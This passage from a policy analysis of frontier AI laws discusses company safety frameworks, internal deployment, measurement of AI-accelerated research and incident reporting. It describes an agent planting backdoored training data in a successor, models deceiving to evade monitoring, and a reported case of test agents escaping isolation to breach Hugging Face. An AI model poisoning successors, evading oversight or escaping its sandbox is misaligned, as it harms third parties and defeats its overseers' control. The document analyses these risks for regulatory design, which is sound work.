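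Across all twelve revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where a company published an account of its changes, 70% of weakenings were not mentioned in it on the strict count, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for automated AI research at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

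The lenient figure is more reliable than the strict one. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled disputes himself, while Claude models did the first coding and the reliability checks. Two other Claude models coded a sample, classifying each change as announced, partly announced or silent, and their agreement with Zhu fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were between announced and partly announced, which affects only the strict count. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers the two rates to 49% and 20%.

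SB 53's duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have helped so far. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five after, though eight revisions are too few to say much about cause. xAI gave no explanation for its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. That seems inconsistent with the duty if the document is xAI's SB 53 framework, but xAI may, like Anthropic, keep a separate one for California.

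Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy with all edits marked, provides most of this information. Anthropic's redline for one small revision marked all five material changes, while its two prose accounts missed two of them. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, which had 86. Word processors produce redlines automatically, so a duty to publish one would add almost no work and should pass the proportionality test easily. It would let readers see where a company had weakened its promises, though it wouldn't prevent the company from doing so.

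### Redactions, trade secrets and security

The three state laws let a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The security case for withholding some details from published reports is strong. A report that explains exactly which prompts defeat a model's safeguards against biological weapons would help people trying to build them, and a detailed plan of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them. The trade-secret case serves companies' own interests more, but it has some merit, because a full account of the tests could give a research method to a rival with weaker safeguards.

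Both arguments justify keeping some facts from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential. In California the developer decides which redactions are "necessary", and no official routinely receives the unredacted text. Under the EU Code the AI Office receives it, and in Illinois the outside auditor will receive it from 2028. New York's regulator can require developers to submit their frameworks, and could use that power to ask for complete copies.

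Such access creates extra copies that can leak, and a small office may struggle to read what it receives. But without it, a false statement hidden by a redaction would probably be discovered only through a whistleblower or a lawsuit, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times.

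## Rules for AI used inside the company

Most of the duties described so far begin at release, because a chatbot can do little harm to the public before then. Release is too late for a system that helps to build its successor, because such a system can speed up research and do damage from the day the company's staff first use it.

### Months of work before release

OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the company released it in March 2023. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, in May 2025. The agent had already made Google's AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on. Anthropic gave staff several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training, before its release in February 2026, and a growing number of staff used them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects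 these cases from the companies' own documents. It also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

GPT-5.3-Codex, also from February 2026, comes closest to RSI. According to the announcement that Dean Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, OpenAI's team used early versions to improve the training of later ones. Researchers also used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for the release. A law that first applied at release would not have covered any of this work.

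Outsiders also learn that a model exists when a company releases it. Customers complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors study it, whether or not the company cooperates. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use produces none of these signals, although it affects how soon the next public models arrive and what they can do.

### What a research agent can reach

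Customers reach a public model through a narrow interface with filters and usage limits. An AI agent that does research inside the company needs far more access. It may read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Companies also often use "helpful-only" versions internally, trained to comply with any request, because refusals interfere with research.

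*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, compares this access to an insider's. An attacker who took control of such an agent could steal code, data or models. The attacker could also use the agent to influence the models it helps to build, which would be harder to notice. For instance, if the agent added a few thousand doctored examples to a successor's training data, the successor might behave normally in tests but misbehave when given a particular phrase.

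The agent might do this without an attacker. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems with aims of their own could "poison" their successors' development. They also warn that people may lose the skill needed to spot the problem as they do less of the research themselves, and this risk seems at least as important.

Companies have reasons to protect a valuable model, but strong protection is slow and expensive. It can mean cutting development computers off from the internet, vetting suppliers and monitoring staff. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages such protection, because the company that first gets a very capable research model gains a lead that compounds. A purely voluntary approach would therefore let companies decide how much protection to use, even though every delay puts them at a disadvantage.

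### What American law reaches

All three state laws address internal use separately from release, both in the topics that frameworks must cover and in the confidential risk summaries that large developers send to the state.

| Law | Review before internal use | Summaries of internal risk |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Before "extensive" use | Normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services |
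| New York, RAISE Act | Before "extensive" use | Every three months, to an office of the financial regulator |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Regularly, to the state emergency agency |
| FRONTIER Act (if passed) | Before any use | Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another reasonable schedule |

No state defines "extensive". Kwon and Casper note that the term could refer to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on its output. A developer could therefore call a model experimental even while that model writes most of the code for the next one.

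The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because the framework it requires must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally at all. But the bill drops the separate framework topic on internal risk, including its explicit mention of models that get around oversight. It also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, and defines "deploy" as giving the model to a third party. A model that became much more capable through further training but stayed inside the company would therefore apparently not count as substantially modified.

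The federal bill provides stronger checks, because independent verification and emergency orders would extend to internal use. If a very large developer's verification organisation found that new capabilities had invalidated its last favourable assessment, the organisation would also have to file an extra report within seven days of that finding.

### The European dispute

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that its developer never sells, because the Act treats models and systems differently. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes what the model needs to act, such as an interface, tools and permissions. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market, so a developer could argue that a model kept on its own servers has not been placed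 on the market.

Pistillo answers with an argument in three steps:

1. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
2. A company that wants a model to do research must build it into a system, because a bare model can't run code or start an experiment.
3. Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

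The duties for general-purpose models would then begin when staff in the EU started using the research agent. They might begin even if the agent ran in California, because Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems abroad whose output people use in the EU. Pistillo adds that the Commission's guidelines give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market.

There are good arguments against this reading. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also exempts a model that its provider uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Alder, the invented market leader, would struggle to show that the agent building its next product is not essential to its products. Birch, the invented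 research company, would have a much better case if it stopped selling access to its models.

Article 2(6) also excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exception is narrow, and he borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation treats work on less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, as scientific research, and separates it from work to develop a product or improve production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would be exempt, but an agent that makes training runs more efficient would not.

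The analogy is helpful but limited. Pistillo himself mentions the Large Hadron Collider, which is pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law, which counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. A method that starts as basic research may also end up in the next commercial model.

His conclusion seems right for companies that also sell their models, but it is not certain. The third step of his argument depends on a recital, and he argues elsewhere in the same commentary that a recital cannot override the Act's articles. Kwon and Casper also conclude that the Act would cover most models used internally, but they rely on Pistillo for this, so their agreement adds little independent support.

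Recital 110 lists models "training other models" among the systemic risks, which shows that the drafters had self-improving AI in mind. But the recital describes the risks a provider should consider once the Act covers its model, and does not extend the Act to more models.

Signatories to the Code of Practice must address the recital's concern by treating the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and assessing a covered model throughout its life, including before release. The model report must describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, and which techniques it plans to use for further development over the next six months. The American laws require nothing this specific about research use. But the report is due when the company places the model on the market, so the outcome of the dispute over that phrase will also determine when the AI Office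 receives it.

### Why regulators lose track

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Besides unclear scope, one gap they found is that the laws are written for stable products. A company has reason to keep a public model steady because customers build on it, but it can change an internal model every day. Staff may train the internal model further on the company's code, give it new tools, or copy it into several specialised versions.

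Suppose a company assesses a model in January and makes small changes every day in February. By March, the model may be able to do things that nobody assessed, although no single change looked important enough to report. The EU Code partly deals with this by requiring an update when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to more tools. But the company decides what is material, and it can judge each change separately.

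Regulators also have trouble finding out which internal models exist. The Senate bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials can't make that demand of a company they don't know about. Registration under the FRONTIER Act would help only in part, because a large developer would have to name its owners, offices and contacts, but not its models.

The state laws also don't require companies to provide the evidence behind their quarterly summaries, so an agency largely has to take the company's word. Kwon and Casper studied the texts of the laws, not how agencies have used them, and they wrote before Illinois added an outside audit, though that audit is only annual. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting rules either cover AI research inside companies poorly or don't specify what to measure.

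### One model from training to release

Alder's next model shows how these rules fit together. Its timeline runs into 2028 because some Illinois duties start only in January of that year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The example assumes that Congress passed the FRONTIER Act at the end of 2026. Alder has already registered where required and published its framework, and it sends its risk summaries on the first day of March, June, September and December. Some of its engineers work in Dublin.

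| Date | What happens | What each law first requires for this model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2027 | Alder settles on a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP | EU: probably a notice to the Commission by 15 December |
| 1 March 2028 (day 0) | Training ends | No new report or review |
| 2 March (day 1) | Twenty engineers, some in Dublin, start using the model as a coding agent | FRONTIER Act: a review before this use. EU, on Pistillo's reading: the model report |
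| 1 April (day 31) | Thousands of copies run experiments for the whole research staff | California, New York and Illinois: a review before this use, if it is "extensive" |
| 1 June (day 92) | Alder sends its next risk summaries | All three states and the FRONTIER Act: the first summary that can cover the model's use |
| 1 September (day 184) | Alder releases the model | All three states and the FRONTIER Act: the model report. EU, on the narrow reading: the model report |

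On day 0, Alder must already keep any promises in its framework about protecting unreleased weights. A critical safety incident at any point would trigger a separate reporting deadline.

The EU model report could be due on day 1 or day 184, depending on what "placing on the market" means. In the United States, no official is sure to hear about the model's use before day 92. By then, thousands of copies have been doing research for two months. If Alder had released the model after only two months, METR's average lead, the release would have come before the first summary was due.

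Even the June summary may include little about self-improvement. It must summarise Alder's assessments of catastrophic risk, but it needn't include how much of the work of building the next model the current one is doing. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of such figures.

### The burden on ordinary research

One objection to rules on internal use is that they would slow research, which consists largely of trying things. A laboratory may produce dozens of versions of a model in a week and discard most of them. If each one needed a formal risk review before an engineer could run it, the reviews would take longer than the experiments. Safety research would suffer too, because researchers who study dangerous behaviour need models without the usual safeguards.

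In Hyperdimensional, Ball makes a more general version of the objection. He doubts that officials could write technical standards that improve on what companies already do, and thinks their standards would probably make safety worse. But he accepts a duty to disclose and wants outsiders to check that companies follow their own plans. His argument therefore counts against fixed rules on how to run an internal model, and much less against the state laws, which mostly require companies to describe and follow their own procedures.

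Several narrower designs would exempt most experiments. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work, gives the model access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. The duties would then cover an agent that writes training code every day, but not a version that an engineer tries for an afternoon. But the regulator would have to trust the company's account of how it used the model.

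They also consider a limit on the total computation spent running a model internally. Twenty testers would stay below a sensible limit for a long time, while thousands of agents working day and night would soon pass it. Usage records make the limit fairly easy to check. Total computation is a cruder measure of danger, however, because a model that summarises meetings could use more computation than one that redesigns the training process.

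The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers capabilities to improve advanced AI systems when the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that they could have serious implications for national security or public safety. This leaves out routine work, but a company could avoid forming that belief by not looking closely at its model.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a proposal for a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. The rule would be easy to understand and would affect only one kind of use, but it would still be a significant burden because it would also hold back safety work that depends on the model.

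The FRONTIER Act instead narrows its rules by company size. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains, only very large developers face the Act's strictest check, which is on whether their internal safety practices are adequate. Birch, the company whose models do mostly AI research, is therefore exempt from that check.

For the gap before day 92, the limit on computation seems the best of these triggers, provided that a company that crosses it only has to send the regulator a short notice. The company would have a week to report that the model exists, what it is doing and what it can access. This would add almost no burden and would not affect small experiments, so it should pass the proportionality test. The limit would have to apply to all versions of a model combined, or a company could stay below it by making copies.

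## Measuring and disclosing AI's part in AI research

A regulator notified that a model has begun doing research would know where to look, but not how much faster the research has become. No American law requires companies to report this speedup, though some publish figures, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outsider's estimate for one of them. Anyone drafting a reporting duty must first choose what companies should measure, and the easiest things to count are poor guides to speed.

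### What a company could count

The share of code that AI writes is easy to collect because software teams already record who made each change. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But this share doesn't measure how much time AI saves, since an engineer might have written the same code just as quickly. It also leaves out other parts of research, such as choosing the question, waiting for the experiment and interpreting the result.

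Growth in total code output is a little more informative. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used Anthropic's code figures to argue that its researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive as they would be without AI. Others at METR disagree, and an example helps explain why. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI raises their code output eightfold while their other work stays the same.

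- If code can partly replace other work, progress might follow $P = \sqrt{C \times W}$, where $C$ is code and $W$ is other work. Progress then rises by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 times.
- If every advance needs fixed amounts of both, progress can't even double. Instant coding would at best let researchers spend all their time on the other half of the job, so most of the extra code must be waste.

A commenter on Kwa's post describes something like the second case, in which a team tests many more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

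A company can also estimate the share of research tasks that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising the work. This measure is closer to the distinction between weak and strong recursion because it concerns who directs the research. But the share doesn't show which tasks matter. An AI system that leads a quarter of the tasks might be tidying datasets, while people make the few decisions that determine how good the next model is. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so an outsider would want to re-rate a sample.

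OpenAI describes a level of ability instead of a share. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's own measurements, a person still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The two companies' measures can't be converted into each other, so a regulator couldn't use them to tell which company had automated more of its research.

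The computation that a company gives to AI-run experiments is harder to inflate, since chips and electricity cost money, but it is difficult to decide which experiments count as AI-run. If an engineer types one instruction and an agent launches 500 training runs, a company could attribute the runs to either of them. The total can also mislead, because an agent that gets better at choosing experiments may need fewer of them, and so use less computation while contributing more.

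The rate at which models improve reflects the result of all this work, including any delays that coding figures miss, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. A new training method can therefore produce much the same acceleration as automated research.

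The cleanest way to isolate AI's contribution would be a controlled trial in which researchers do some tasks with AI and some without, assigned at random. METR has run such trials with software developers, but it reported in February that the latest one no longer gave a reliable answer (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it struggled to time people who ran several agents at once. A regulator that ordered a frontier AI developer to run a trial would probably meet the same problems.

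### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a list of what the team saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal documents on autonomous research. But Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

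The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, which is about two years of earlier progress per year.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
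|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks. The figure of 1.4 is a reason for caution. Bot Mutiny explains that METR sees two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

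Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, its technical report on the model, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A disclosure duty that counted only released models would have missed the most recent part of the acceleration.

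METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would still be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR considers the figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though the researchers described "signs of life".

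The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, users of the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. Infobae notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain doesn't equal the company's. The two results needn't conflict. If AI makes half the work in a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 54% as long, a speed-up of only 1.8 times.

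METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. A law that let companies report automation through staff surveys would therefore produce impressive-looking numbers with very little value as evidence.

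METR's benchmark estimate may be too high because AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if further automation is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on a growing number of the benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure improvement. The evidence that Anthropic's pace has risen is stronger than the evidence for any particular number, and the share of the rise due to AI is the least certain part.

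### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published study. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR accepts that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

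Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

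McCandlish's second reason is a good reason to keep the method from competitors, but, like the arguments for redacting safety frameworks, it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a regulator. thezvi would have accepted the redactions to get the study, but he also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a clearer idea of what a public version can leave out, because METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up of research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one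 of the private report's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

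SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would probably not help here. The public wording matched the private central estimate, so Anthropic could argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the public version omitted the uncertainty around the estimate. A duty to publish the central figure with its range would have fixed that without revealing anything about Anthropic's methods.

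Higher spending could also explain the acceleration. A company that buys more chips can train larger models, and a single unusually large model can raise an index without changing the long-run trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. But a company could also speed up by running more experiments, or by paying for more AI agents to work on them. Using more agents is still automation, but its pace depends on the budget as well as on how good the agents are.

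Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny lists this among the study's process points, but it also matters for policy. Faster research is less worrying if safety work speeds up too, and the study can't show whether it does.

### When a speed-up sustains itself

A company can double its pace without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Each advance makes AI systems better at research, which brings the next advance closer. But it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next advance takes more work. A paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed on METR's website in July 2026 models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration.

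A simplified version of the condition needs only two numbers. Let $f$ be the factor by which one doubling of AI capability multiplies total research effort, and let $d$ be the factor by which the next doubling needs more effort than the last. If $T_n$ is the time that doubling number $n$ takes, then

$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if $f$ is greater than $d$, and more time if $f$ is smaller. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each one needs 1.5 times the effort of the one before.

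| | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds nothing ($f = 1$) | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |
| AI helps somewhat ($f = 1.2$) | 15 months | 19 months | 23 months |
| AI helps a lot ($f = 1.8$) | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |

AI speeds up research in both of the lower rows, and researchers in both would truthfully report that it helps, but progress accelerates only in the last row. A rising pace doesn't prove that the feedback is self-sustaining, because a company that adds chips or staff every year can shorten its doublings even when $f$ is below $d$. The factors can also change. If the number of AI researchers grows faster than the supply of chips they need, they will have to wait to run experiments and $f$ will fall.

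METR's study bears on the condition but doesn't settle it. The team saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computation that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Outsiders can't estimate $f$ and $d$ from the published text, because Anthropic redacted the details they would need about algorithmic progress and bottlenecks.

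A growing share of tasks led by AI doesn't show how hard the remaining tasks are or how much effort the next advance will need. Forecasts that extrapolate from current trends are therefore much weaker evidence than METR's measurement of what has already happened. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These forecasts are still useful warnings about how little time a legislature may have.

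### What a law could require

METR's study suggests that companies could provide much of the information missing from current reports with modest effort. The study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. Two of the Anthropic researchers who know the subject best also spent a lot of time helping, but the company already collected most of the data.

The quarterly risk summaries under the state laws would be a natural place for such figures, with a shorter version for the public. The table shows one way to divide the figures between the two.

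| Figure | For the public | For the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement, including unreleased models | Ratio to a fixed earlier period, with its range | Scores and the full calculation |
| Research tasks that AI leads | Share, definition and who made the ratings | A random sample of tasks with their ratings |
| Computation for AI-run experiments | Change since the last report | Totals, divided between capabilities and safety |
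| Human checking of AI's work | Hours of review compared with AI's output | Records for the most sensitive systems |
| Expected bottlenecks | Whether the company expects its pace to rise | Estimates, forecasts and reasons |

The row on human checking concerns oversight more than speed. If AI raises code output eightfold and staff spend the same total time reviewing it, they spend an eighth as long on each line. A company could therefore be losing control of its own research even if its benchmark results are excellent.

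Such a duty should pass the proportionality test for large developers. It serves a legitimate aim, costs little compared with a training run, and keeps the methods McCandlish wants to protect out of the public version. METR has already published the most important public figure, the pace of improvement, with Anthropic's agreement. Purely voluntary disclosure would be less restrictive, but it lets the company decide what to redact and whether to repeat the exercise. In the month METR published, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may want to seem fast-moving to investors and careful to regulators, which is a good reason to fix the measure in advance.

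The law would have to define its terms precisely. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, and a company's answer could change its figures a good deal. Almost no tasks would count as AI-led if the AI had to work without any instructions, but most might soon count if it only had to write the first plan. A company could also report slower progress by replacing a benchmark on which its models had improved quickly with one on which they had improved more slowly. The regulator could address both problems by requiring the company to recalculate earlier figures whenever it changes a definition or a test.

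Small developers need different figures. Estimating a trend takes a series of models, and Birch, the invented research company, might train only one or two a year, so any estimate of its pace of improvement would be mostly noise. Birch can still report how much computation it gives to AI-run experiments and how many hours its staff spend checking the results. Its accounts and computer logs would provide most of this information.

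Even a well-designed measure of pace would be slow to show a change. Suppose Anthropic had improved its models at 1.9 times the old rate for ten months and then doubled that rate for the last two. The average for the year would be 2.2, well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a regulator could not tell a sudden second acceleration from ordinary uncertainty in the annual figure. Computation and agent spending would show a change sooner, since a company can total them every week. A regulator that wants an early warning should therefore ask for those figures monthly and use the benchmark trend to check, some months later, whether the extra activity produced better models.

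## Reporting safety incidents

Regulators receive quarterly summaries and yearly figures, but an accident can happen between reports. Frontier AI laws therefore also require developers to report critical safety incidents, which are events serious enough that an authority should hear about them within days. How much the authority learns depends mainly on which events count as incidents and when the time limit for reporting starts.

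### Which events count

SB 53, in the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

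Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. It is also the most relevant to RSI, because it could cover an agent that hides its changes to a successor's training data. But it requires deception, so an agent that openly ignored its instructions might not be covered.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* uses the same four definitions. Illinois appears to use them too, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's core requirements as substantially the same. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act drops the requirement that a weight breach or loss of control cause death or injury. But it doesn't define loss of control, so even an agent that kept running for a minute after an engineer told it to stop might count.

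The EU Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. The deadline is probably shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death because the breach may still be spreading.

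| Text | What counts | Who is told | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | An office of the financial regulator | 72 hours | A determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | Attorney general and state emergency agency | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
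| FRONTIER Act (if passed) | The same four, but weight breaches and loss of control count without injury | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cyberattacks | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved |

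The American texts add a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* confirms both this rule and the 72-hour deadline for Illinois.

None of these reporting deadlines runs from the incident itself. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53's deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the reporting section of the enacted law, also in Counsel Stack, counts from discovery. A company could investigate for weeks before it accepts that it has "discovered" an incident in the legal sense. Illinois and the federal bill make this delay harder by counting from reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section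 1422* includes both starting points but doesn't specify which applies when they fall on different days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, with reduced safeguards, could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had intended to isolate from the internet. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had asked them to attempt advanced attacks, but not on another company. According to OpenAI's first account, reported in Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, they were looking for information that would help them with the test.

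Hugging Face found the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The next day it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, alongside independent reports from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. The reports found that over a thousand agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. The public learned a good deal about the incident within seven weeks, though OpenAI published most of it by choice.

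### The Medicare case

A second incident took much longer to come to light. An AI system gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The access was discovered in August and reported to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The table applies each deadline to both cases, counting from 20 July for Hugging Face and from 31 August, the latest possible date of discovery, for Medicare.

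| Text | Hugging Face deadline | Latest Medicare deadline | Did the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 4 August | 15 September | Probably not, because the law was in force but loss of control counts only with death or injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 23 July | 3 September | No, because the law takes effect in 2027, and its definition has the same limit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 23 July | 3 September | No, for the same reasons |
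| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | 3 September | No, because it is only a bill, though its definition could cover both cases |
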